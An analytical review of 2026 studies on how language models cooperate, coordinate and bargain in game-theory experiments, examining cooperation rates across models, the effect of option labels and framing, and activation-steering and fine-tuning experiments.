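When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 got the alternating pattern right from the fifth round onwards, but it still didn't act on its predictions. When prompted to think through the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate. In an experiment with 195 people, this kind of prompting led GPT-4 and its human partners to coordinate more often in battle of the sexes, and raised the people's scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but had no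 detectable effect on scores.

In the original tests, the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, so the failure to alternate may not apply to models that reason before answering. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, still concludes that models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly", based largely on studies of GPT-4 and other older models. Tests of newer models suggest that cooperation varies far more between models than coordination does.

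### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso's tests, published in April 2026, covered 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. The cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent and combine results from ten of the games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three others. The other 28 games tested coordination, competition, bargaining, trust, fairness, risk and strategic reasoning.

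Models differed much less in coordination and competitiveness. Coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Scores on a competitiveness index, based on auctions and a game about dividing troops between battlefields, ranged from 0.28 to 0.38. Affonso concludes that models are similarly competent at strategic games and differ mainly in how cooperative they are.

The coordination rate, however, is a poor measure of disposition. It is the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice, averaged over battle of the sexes, the stag hunt, matching pennies and a game about finding an obvious meeting point. In the stag hunt, two players who always hunt hare have the same rate as two who always hunt stag. In matching pennies, one player is trying not to match. Two models could therefore have the same coordination rate while behaving differently in each game.

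Chicken is more informative, although the supplement has no table of results by model. Its risk-taking rate is the share of chicken rounds in which a model chose the risky option, and 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09. Fifteen models had cooperation rates below 40 per cent, so at least ten of them gave way in more than 90 per cent of chicken rounds. A model's reluctance to cooperate in dilemmas was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would take the risky option in chicken.

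Giving way so often may have reduced the models' own payoffs. Sixteen of the models played each other, and at least eleven of them almost always gave way. Going straight against such a partner earns more in that round, though a player might still give way for fear of retaliation later.

Affonso also reports that cooperative models did not demand less in bargaining. In one game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent, apparently regardless of cooperation rate. But that range comes from games between models, which included none of the four Claude models that cooperated about 70 per cent of the time. Anthropic's models reportedly demanded 32 to 41 per cent and OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which looks like the relationship Affonso says is absent. Figures for each model would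 be needed to tell whether the more cooperative ones demanded less. Modest demands aren't always good for the pair, since two players who each ask for 40 tokens leave 20 unclaimed.

Trust seems to be more closely related to cooperation. In trust games, one player sends money that triples on the way, and the other decides how much to return. GPT-5 Nano scored lowest on Affonso's trust index, at 0.03, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 0.66. LLaMA 3.3 70B is an exception, with a trust score of 0.59 but a cooperation rate of only 19.9 per cent.

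### How far the comparison between models holds

The nine frontier models in Affonso's study played each game only once against each opponent, and all their opponents were fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Combining the ten cooperation games still gives a reasonable estimate for each model. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 64 to 79 per cent. But a single game such as chicken provides only a handful of trials per model, too few to show how that model plays it.

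The other 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, also played against each other and themselves. The two groups therefore faced different partners, which affects how often a reciprocating model cooperates. When Claude Opus 4.6 could respond to a previous move, its partner had just cooperated in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's frontier models cooperate about 30 percentage points more than its cheaper ones because they are more capable. Part of that gap may come from how often their partners cooperated. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to cooperation and defection as it actually did, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time after the first round instead of 37, closing nearly half the gap. This is only a rough estimate, because Haiku's own defections probably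 made some of its partners less cooperative.

### Reciprocity and the final round

The table shows how some of the models responded to their partners and what they did at the end of ten-round games. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
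| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperated straight after a defection, and compares them to a player who punishes a single betrayal forever. But tit-for-tat never cooperates straight after a defection either. The two strategies differ only after the partner resumes cooperating, and the figures don't show that case separately. Testing the models against the partner that Akata and colleagues used, which defected once and then cooperated, would distinguish the two.

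LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated less often after its partner cooperated (14.3 per cent of the time) than after its partner defected (22.2 per cent), so a partner who wanted its cooperation had a reason to defect.

The final round helps to show why the other models cooperated. Against tit-for-tat in Affonso's standard dilemma, which has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting throughout earns 14. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating at the end, as a selfish player should against tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly kept cooperating, although defecting would have earned it slightly more. Affonso thinks it may have valued cooperation for its own sake. GPT-4 was less cooperative, but Akata and colleagues found that it also didn't adjust its play for the last round.

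### Changes between versions

A model's cooperation rate can change greatly from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, it fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Both trends have exceptions. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as GPT-5.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time.

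Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell to about an eighth of its former level and defection slightly less than doubled. Affonso therefore overstates the change in warning that an organisation upgrading from one to the other would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The practical concern is still sound, because an organisation that had tested the older model's cooperation could not rely on the result for its replacement.

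### Telling a model how similar its partner is

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, published in August 2026, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without extra information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then told each model that its partner's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, and varied that percentage from 0 to 100.

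Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. Most of this change had happened by 60 to 80 per cent similarity. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when similarity was 80 per cent, then fell back to zero. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every similarity level.

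The researchers define a similarity equilibrium to describe the reasoning behind this change. Suppose all players use the same strategy and one of them considers switching to another. In a Nash equilibrium, that player assumes the others will keep their strategy. In a similarity equilibrium, the player assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b, and otherwise keep their strategy. The shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, under this assumption, no switch would raise the player's expected payoff. When b is 0, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. When b is 1, the shared strategy must be one that gives each player the highest expected payoff when everyone uses it.

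The study's dilemma had T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. If both players defect, each earns 1, and switching to cooperation is worth 2b, where b is their similarity, so switching is better when b is above one half. If both cooperate, each earns 2, and switching to defection is worth b + 3(1 − b), which is better only when b is below one half. The model therefore predicts that players will change from defecting to cooperating at 50 per cent similarity. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation, which lowered the predicted thresholds to 20 and 10 per cent, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost all the time once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent.

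This reasoning is controversial. The players choose separately, so one player's decision doesn't cause the other's, and defecting earns one point more whatever the partner does. GPT-5.4 mini made this argument and defected even at 100 per cent similarity. The opposing argument is that a player who expects a near-copy to reach the same conclusion can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. The researchers don't try to settle which view is right, and use their equilibrium mainly to describe how models behave.

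This cooperation doesn't require any concern for the other player. The researchers used another model to classify the tested models' reasoning, and found that they nearly always considered their own payoff and rarely considered the total payoff. A model that cooperates with a near-copy for the sake of its own payoff might have no cooperative disposition to carry into another game.

### The same signal in other games

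A similarity score should affect play differently in each game. The table compares equilibrium predictions with the behavior of five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B.

| Game | Prediction | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate above 50% similarity | Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated fully at high similarity |
| Public goods, three players | Contribute above 50% similarity | Only Gemini contributed at high rates, from 60% similarity |
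| Stag hunt | Hunting stag together is stable at any similarity | Mostly hunted stag without a signal, and less often at low similarity |
| Chicken | Go straight less often as similarity rises | Mostly gave way 90% of the time without a signal, and usually always with one |

In the public goods game, each contribution of 1 grew to 1.5 and was split equally among the three players. If nobody is contributing, a player who starts to gives up 1, gets back 0.5 from their own contribution and expects another b from the two partners. Contributing is therefore worthwhile when b is above one half, as in the dilemma. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude never contributed at all. The researchers note that at 50 per cent similarity there is only a 25 per cent chance that both partners will follow, but this doesn't explain the difference, because one partner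 following is still worth half as much as two. The models seem to have been worse at recognising the same incentive with more players.

In the stag hunt, both players get their best possible payoff when both hunt stag, so neither then has a reason to switch, whatever their similarity score. But a low score can make a player doubt that the partner will hunt stag. Claude hunted stag less often at every score below 80 per cent than with no score, though always at least half the time.

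In Chicken, both drivers got 0 if they both gave way and −10 if they crashed. If only one went straight, that driver got 1 and the other got −1. Suppose both always give way and one considers going straight with a small probability ε. The expected gain is ε(1 − b) − 10bε², which is positive for a small enough ε unless the similarity b is exactly 1, so always giving way is not an equilibrium below full similarity. If both drivers go straight with the same probability, the equilibrium probability is (1 − b)/(10(1 + b)), which is 10 per cent with no similarity and about 1 per cent at 80 per cent similarity. The models that always gave way at high similarity were very close to this prediction.

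When told that their partner was 0 per cent similar to them, Gemma always went straight and Gemini gave way only 70 per cent of the time. Their reasoning was that a completely different partner would do the opposite, so the two players would not both go straight. In the equilibrium model, zero similarity means only that the partner decides independently, and an independent partner might go straight too.

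Models also tended to accept similarity scores that were irrelevant to the game. Gemini and Claude cooperated more when told that they were similar to their partner, even if the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised such scores as meaningless, but still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. An opponent could exploit this by inventing a high score and then defecting.

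### Why models defect once but cooperate repeatedly

Two models appear in both studies. In Affonso's repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8 per cent, but both defected almost every time in the single-round dilemma. These results don't necessarily conflict, since repetition can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

Gemini's behaviour fits this explanation well, since its cooperation also fell sharply in Affonso's final round. Defecting in the single-round dilemma and cooperating repeatedly with a partner who reciprocated were both right choices for its own payoff. An evaluator would call the model selfish after using only the single-round dilemma, but might call it cooperative after looking only at the early rounds of repeated play.

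The studies also differed in their instructions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* told models to maximise their own points, while Affonso's example prompt contains no such instruction. Some of the difference in results may come from the instructions rather than from repetition. A direct test would change only the number of rounds and keep the model, instructions and payoffs the same.

A single-round test with a stranger would be especially useful for Claude Opus 4.6, which was not among the nine models in the single-round study. If it defected, its final-round cooperation would look more like loyalty to a partner or a habit of reciprocating than general concern for others.

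Claude 4.5 Opus, its predecessor, did cooperate in the dilemmas in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which uses games to study AI safety risks. The benchmark scores pairs of models by their joint outcome. Claude scored 0.88 when paired with itself and 0.67 on average with other models. With other models, its score fell by 43.7 points in the prisoner's dilemma, where some partners defected, but by only about 8 to 12 points in chicken, battle of the sexes and the stag hunt. The value of Claude's cooperative choices therefore depended much more on its partner in the prisoner's dilemma than in the other games, but the lower scores don't mean that Claude changed its choices.

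### Newer models and zero-sum games

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are among the newest models with results across several of these games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026), each played only against copies of itself, and a score of 1 meant the best joint outcome. Gemini scored 1 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 scored at least 0.86 in four types, including chicken and the stag hunt, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and battle of the sexes.

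GPT-5.6 coordinated well in chicken despite a middling result in the prisoner's dilemma. The same contrast appeared among Affonso's less cooperative models. Smaller models with downloadable weights varied more, with chicken scores from −0.21 to 0.76 and most near zero. Each model played only against copies of itself, so the results don't show how it would treat a partner that exploited its cooperation or refused to give way. None of these studies covers models released after August 2026.

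There is even less evidence about zero-sum play. Affonso included matching pennies and reports that models came close to the equilibrium of choosing each side half the time, but gives no figures by model, so readers cannot check whether the most cooperative models were easier to beat. Akata and colleagues give separate scores for a related family of games in which, whatever the outcome, one player would do better by switching. GPT-4 earned 81% of the most it could have in those games and 87% in prisoner's dilemmas. But the researchers had set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so the models could not randomise, which good play in matching pennies requires.

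A model that chooses heads exactly half the time may still be easy to beat. If it alternates between heads and tails, an opponent who notices can win every round. A useful test would pair each model with an opponent that looks for patterns, and compare the model's losses with how much it cooperates in a dilemma under the same instructions.

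## Whether language models respond to the words or to the payoffs

A language model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may be responding to the payoffs or just favouring an option named "cooperate". The two explanations predict the same behaviour in that game but different transfer to other games. A disposition tied to the word will carry over to any game that uses it, even one where "cooperate" is the harmful choice, but not to games that leave it out.

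Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, swapped the payoffs to test whether models respond to them or to the words. Two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, played the first round of a repeated dilemma with prison sentences as payoffs. In the swapped version, "cooperate" had the usual consequences of "defect", so a player who chose it could go free while the other served five years. When the prompt named the game, both models chose "cooperate" in every run of both versions, whether or not they reasoned first. In the reasoning Ong reproduces, they recommended tit-for-tat because it opens by cooperating, and they overlooked the swap.

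Ong then renamed the options X and Y and removed all mention of prisoners. Across the two versions, the models now chose the option with the cooperative payoffs in 70 to 100 per cent of runs. They had some tendency to cooperate without the word, but in the named game they followed the word rather than the payoffs.

### Four models in a repeated dilemma

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied four open-weight models: Llama-3 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 32B and 72B (B stands for billion parameters). Each model played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the prompt, the researchers named the game, told the model to maximise its own payoff, and stated that mutual defection is the equilibrium.

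When the models had to answer with a single word, the three larger ones cooperated in every round of every run, while the 8B model cooperated about 2 per cent of the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the larger models' behaviour a failure to play the Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the game is played once, but these prompts described a game of many rounds without giving the number. Cooperation benefited both players, earning each 3 points a round instead of 1, though the models may have cooperated for a reason that would mislead them in other games.

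Asking the models to think step by step before answering mostly ended the cooperation. Llama 70B almost never cooperated. Qwen 32B cooperated roughly 22 per cent of the time and Qwen 72B roughly 15 per cent, estimated from how far play was from mutual defection. Under a different instruction, which allowed private reasoning, the three larger models cooperated roughly 40 to 70 per cent of the time, with large differences between runs. The results from one-word answers may therefore be a poor guide to models that normally reason before they act.

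Even in one-word play, the larger models did not cooperate unconditionally. When one played the 8B model, both defected in nearly every round, and the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds. Two different larger models cooperated with each other throughout. The word "cooperate" may therefore set a model's opening move, which a partner's defection can then override. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the 8B model's defection as contagious, but they tested only pairs, so the results don't show that defection would spread through a larger group.

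### Taking the words away

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt in stages to find out what the cooperation depended on. The table shows how often, in percent, the first player cooperated when the models answered with one word.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dilemma | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
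| No name for the game | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No name, every payoff x changed to 2x + 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Options renamed Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The larger models kept cooperating until the words "cooperate" and "defect" were removed, and then played an inconsistent mixture of the two options.

The 8B model changed differently, cooperating far more once the game had no name, even though the payoffs were the same. In the named game, it seems to have recognised the prisoner's dilemma and played the move that textbooks associate with it, rather than responding to the payoffs as its defection had suggested.

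Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 random games with the options named Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas, in which the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time. Part of that drop could come from weaker incentives to cooperate. In one of these dilemmas, mutual cooperation gave each player only 1 more than mutual defection (6 and 7 rather than 5 and 6). The table above is better evidence about the effect of the words, because most of its rows keep the original payoffs.

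Without familiar names, the models were also poor at finding equilibria. Qwen 72B came close to one in 42 per cent of the 48 games, Qwen 32B in 17 per cent, Llama 8B in 8 per cent and Llama 70B in none. With ordinary random sampling, no model came close in any of the twelve games whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise.

Payoffs can have little effect on a model's choices even in a named game such as matching pennies. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos set the models to give their most likely answer every time, two copies of Llama 70B alternated between heads and tails in step, as did two copies of Qwen 72B. In each pair, the copy rewarded when the coins matched won all 50 rounds. The losing copy kept making the same choices as the winner, although its prompt showed that it would earn points by choosing differently. Even so, each copy showed heads exactly half the time.

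### A late surge towards cooperation

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called activations. The model converts the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens method applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would have answered if it had stopped there.

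Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to the 8B model, using prompts in which both players had defected in every earlier round. The model leaned towards defecting through the first 24 of its 32 layers. The probability of cooperating then rose sharply to 95 per cent in the second-to-last layer and fell to 39 per cent in the last. This late rise did not occur when the options were Circle and Square.

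Two larger models showed a similar surge, to 97 per cent, but a smaller final drop, to 82 per cent for Llama 70B and 59 for Qwen 72B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the models rank in the same order by these final figures as by their cooperation after step-by-step reasoning. This is wrong because Llama 70B had the highest final figure but almost never cooperated after reasoning. Its score of 0 on their measure means mutual defection by their own definition, but they read it as full cooperation. The final figures fit the one-word answers better, since both larger models cooperated there and the 8B model did not.

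The surge also appears in the version of the 8B model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. That version has no final drop and ends up strongly favouring cooperation. The later training therefore seems to have restrained an existing tendency, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest came from the cooperative tone of most human writing.

### Steering the same model in four games

Activation steering tests whether a pattern inside a model affects its choices. Researchers average the model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. They can then add the resulting direction to the activations while the model processes a new prompt.

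In the 8B model, adding a direction from the prisoner's dilemma raised the probability of cooperating from 39 to 82 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the probability to less than 1 per cent. Strong steering also made the model's text incoherent. A more precise method, which fixed the direction's strength at one layer and one position in the text, varied cooperation from 0 to 92.5 per cent and left the text fluent.

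Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then used the same direction in the other three games. If it represented a general cooperative trait, adding it should have made the model hunt stag more often. The correlations in the table show how consistently an action became more or less likely as steering increased. A correlation of 1 means that every increase made the action more likely.

| Game | Action measured | Correlation | Effect of adding the direction |
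|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 0.93 | More cooperation |
| Stag hunt | Hunt stag | −0.82 | More hare hunting |
| Battle of the sexes | Go to the opera | Between −0.14 and 0.14 | Little change, except at strengths that made the text incoherent |
| Matching pennies | Choice of side | 0.42 | No reliable change |

The stag hunt result is hard to reconcile with a general cooperative trait. In this version, two players who hunt stag together get 4 points each, a player who hunts hare always gets 3, and a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Switching from stag to hare can't help the other player, and a partner who is hunting stag loses 4 points. Caring more about the partner should therefore never push a player towards hare.

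Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out that the direction can't represent only the word "defect", because of its effect in the stag hunt. It could represent departing from the pattern of earlier rounds, though they don't test this. In the dilemma prompts, both players had kept defecting, so departing from the pattern meant cooperating. If the players in the stag hunt prompts had kept hunting stag, departing from the pattern would mean hunting hare.

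Another reason for caution is that the direction was hard to find again. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the procedure on three new sets of prompts, they got almost the same direction each time, but it was nearly unrelated to the original. Fixing this new direction at its highest strength produced at most 51 per cent cooperation.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, got more consistent results with a direction from a broader source. They built an altruism direction for Qwen2.5-7B from everyday moral dilemmas about, for example, charity and helping coworkers. Adding it raised the model's average gift in a dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100 and increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. But all six of their games had an obviously generous choice, and none was a stag hunt, chicken or a zero-sum game, so the results can't show whether the altruism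 would lead to good choices where generosity is useless or harmful.

Sun and Zhang also found that when they steered a model towards forgiveness in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it, its explanations sounded more forgiving, but it sent the partner less money.

### What models take from the payoffs

Some models respond to payoffs even when the option names carry no meaning. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four open models on 144 single-round games, using letters as labels and balancing their order. In each game, each player ranked the four outcomes from 1 to 4. The models chose the action that game theory favours 71 to 89 per cent of the time.

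Ferraz and colleagues could tell from a model's activations which action the model's own payoffs favoured, assuming the other player chose at random, but they couldn't detect the other player's incentive. An agent that considers only its own payoffs and assumes a random partner has little basis for telling some games apart. On the 1-to-4 scale, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma averages 3 and cooperating averages 2, while both actions average 2.5 in the stag hunt and chicken. Such an agent would have a reason to defect in the dilemma but no reason to prefer either action in the other two games.

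The three models that answered without reasoning behaved much like this, choosing roughly at random when the two averages were equal. In games with two equilibria, they coordinated in 17 to 33 per cent of pairings. GPT-OSS, which reasoned before answering, coordinated in 44 to 56 per cent, about as often as people did.

In games where each player had an action that was best whatever the other did, steering two versions of Qwen2.5 to strengthen the payoff signal pushed them towards that action. The steering had no reliable effect in coordination games or games like matching pennies.

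### The story around the game

Researchers noticed early on that the story around a game can matter as much as its payoffs. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play four single-round games with options named C and D. In one, the "prisoner's delight", cooperating always gives the higher payoff. They set each game in five stories, including a business meeting and a conversation between friends. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reconstructed the cooperation rates for those two stories from the published charts.

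| Model | Story | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Prisoner's delight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Business | 9 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | Friends | 32 | 34 | 34 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | Business | 0 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | Friends | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMa-2 | Business | 3 | 14 | 57 | 86 |
| LLaMa-2 | Friends | 91 | 93 | 100 | 100 |

In the business story, GPT-4 played differently in games where defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff than in games where mutual cooperation does. But it defected in chicken as it did in the prisoner's dilemma, so two copies playing chicken would always have reached mutual defection, the worst outcome for both. In the friends story, it cooperated in all four games.

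That change may not be a mistake. GPT-4 explained one of its choices by writing that the players' goal was to benefit their friendship, so the story may have changed the model's goal. GPT-3.5's play is harder to defend, because it usually defected in the prisoner's delight and once justified this by writing that 2 points was more than 3.

The formatting of a prompt can affect cooperation more than the framing of the game. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports that different framings of a ten-round dilemma changed cooperation by up to 19.3 percentage points, while changing only the format of the players' character descriptions changed it by up to 75.2 points.

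### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same positive number changes the units but not the incentives. A selfish player, a reciprocator and a player who gives the other's payoff a fixed weight should all behave as before. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with five commercial models in 10,000 ten-round dilemmas. Each model played a copy of itself and tried to minimise penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers multiplied by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across those scales.

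| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

A model that placed a fixed value on cooperating, separate from the penalties, should cooperate less as the stakes rise, because that value would matter less relative to the penalties. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 instead cooperated more. Most of the changes occurred at the original scale or below, and Han and colleagues suggest that models may handle small decimals differently from whole numbers.

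The games also came in five languages, and the effect of scale was strongest in English for four of the five models. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties while telling the models to maximise a reward, so the differences may not come from language itself.

Instructions about character sometimes had the opposite effect. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated 14 to 91 percentage points more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude and Gemini followed the instruction, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish.

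The labels may be part of the explanation, because Option A was always the defecting choice and Option B the cooperative one. A model that assumed the first option was cooperative would defect when trying to cooperate. Models can also favour a letter regardless of what it stands for. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found such a preference for the letter A, even when A came second. Swapping the labels in half the games would have separated these effects from a real response to the payoffs.

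### Newer models without the word

Cooperation in newer models doesn't always depend on how the actions are labeled. The most cooperative models in Affonso's repeated games saw only neutral labels, so they must have been responding to something else, such as the payoffs or their partner's earlier moves.

In single-round games, models rarely cooperate when the story is removed as well. *GT-HarmBench* presented 490 prisoner's dilemmas as bare payoffs, and models chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91 per cent of the time on average. Adding payoffs to realistic stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and chicken lowered the share of choices that were best for the pair by 10.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

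Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's steering experiments cover only the 8B model, the same model that defected in the named dilemma. Outside researchers can't repeat them on Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini because the developers don't release those models' weights. They have to test behaviour instead, for example by checking whether a model that cooperates under neutral labels still does so when the harmful option is named "cooperate".

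## Language models trained or prompted to cooperate in one game and tested in others

Researchers who fine-tune a language model choose the game and the reward, so they can then test the model in a different game to see which behaviors transfer. Tennant and colleagues did this most directly, by training a small model on one dilemma and testing it in four other games.

### Four rewards in one dilemma

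Gemma2-2b-it played a repeated prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) against tit-for-tat. Each prompt showed the payoff table and both players' last moves, and asked for one of two action names. Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

| Reward | What the model received for its answer in each round |
|---|---|
| Game (selfish) | Its own payoff |
| Deontological (a norm) | −3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
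| Utilitarian (a welfare goal) | Its own payoff plus the opponent's |
| Mixed | Its own payoff, minus 3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round |

Any answer other than the two action names earned −6.

All four formulas reward an answer only for its own round, which explains why the selfish model became short-sighted as well as selfish. It defected nearly every time, earning 1 point a round against tit-for-tat when steady cooperation would have earned 3.

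The mixed reward makes tit-for-tat the best short-sighted policy. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, but it carries a penalty of 3 if the opponent has cooperated. Models trained on this reward learned to avoid defecting on cooperators, while defecting about half the time overall.

A model could more easily learn the wrong lesson from the utilitarian reward. The payoffs total 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the opponent does. The payoff table also stayed the same throughout training. A model that ignored the table and always chose the cooperative action would have earned the highest possible reward in every round, so the reward did not push it to learn anything more.

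Tennant and colleagues also trained some models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral one for another 500. These models partly unlearned their defection, and in the later tests they played much like models trained only on the moral reward.

### When cooperating defeats the model's own goal

The test games were a stag hunt, chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and "defective coordination". In the last, each player gets 4 if both choose the action labelled "defect", 1 if both choose "cooperate", and 0 if they choose differently.

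The model trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated almost every time in that game, although a utilitarian player should nearly always defect. The pair gets 8 points in total if both players defect, 2 if both cooperate, and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating gives an expected total of 2p and defecting gives 8(1 − p), so cooperating is better only when p is above 80 per cent. The test opponent chose at random, so the expected total was 1 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Defecting would have been right even if the model had assumed that it still faced tit-for-tat, since the pair would get nothing in at most one round and 8 in every round after that.

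The other games could not have exposed this mistake. The table shows the average total payoff from each action against the random opponent.

| Game | Cooperate | Defect | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 | 8 |

In the first four games, no policy earns the pair more than always cooperating, so a model that had learned only to cooperate every time would have scored the same as one that had learned the welfare goal.

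The table also helps explain why Tennant and colleagues found that the trained models came closer to the utilitarian ideal in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, and were further from it in the three coordination games. A perfect sum-maximiser would show the same pattern, because a random opponent often prevents the best outcome. It would fall short of the highest total by 10 per cent in chicken, 17 in the prisoner's dilemma, 31 in the stag hunt and 50 in the other two games. Only the shortfall beyond 50 per cent in defective coordination reflects a mistake by the model.

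### A norm that depends on a label

The model trained on the deontological reward seemed to transfer better. In all five games, it almost never defected after the opponent had cooperated, and it mostly defected after the opponent had defected. Its reward gave no incentive for that retaliation, since cooperating and defecting both earned 0 after the opponent defected.

But in defective coordination, obeying the norm harms both players. Two models that follow it and open with "cooperate" will keep choosing it and get 1 point each, although they could get 4 each by both switching. Switching would not betray anyone, because "cooperate" is only the researchers' label for the action that earns fewer points when both players choose it. A model that had learned not to betray people who help it would therefore have no reason to keep choosing "cooperate". The tested model's good score on the norm in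 this game suggests that it had learned something about the options' names or positions instead.

Bach or Stravinsky has a similar problem. In the version that Tennant and colleagues used, the action labelled "cooperate" selects the model's preferred concert, so a model that always cooperates never gives way to the other player's preference.

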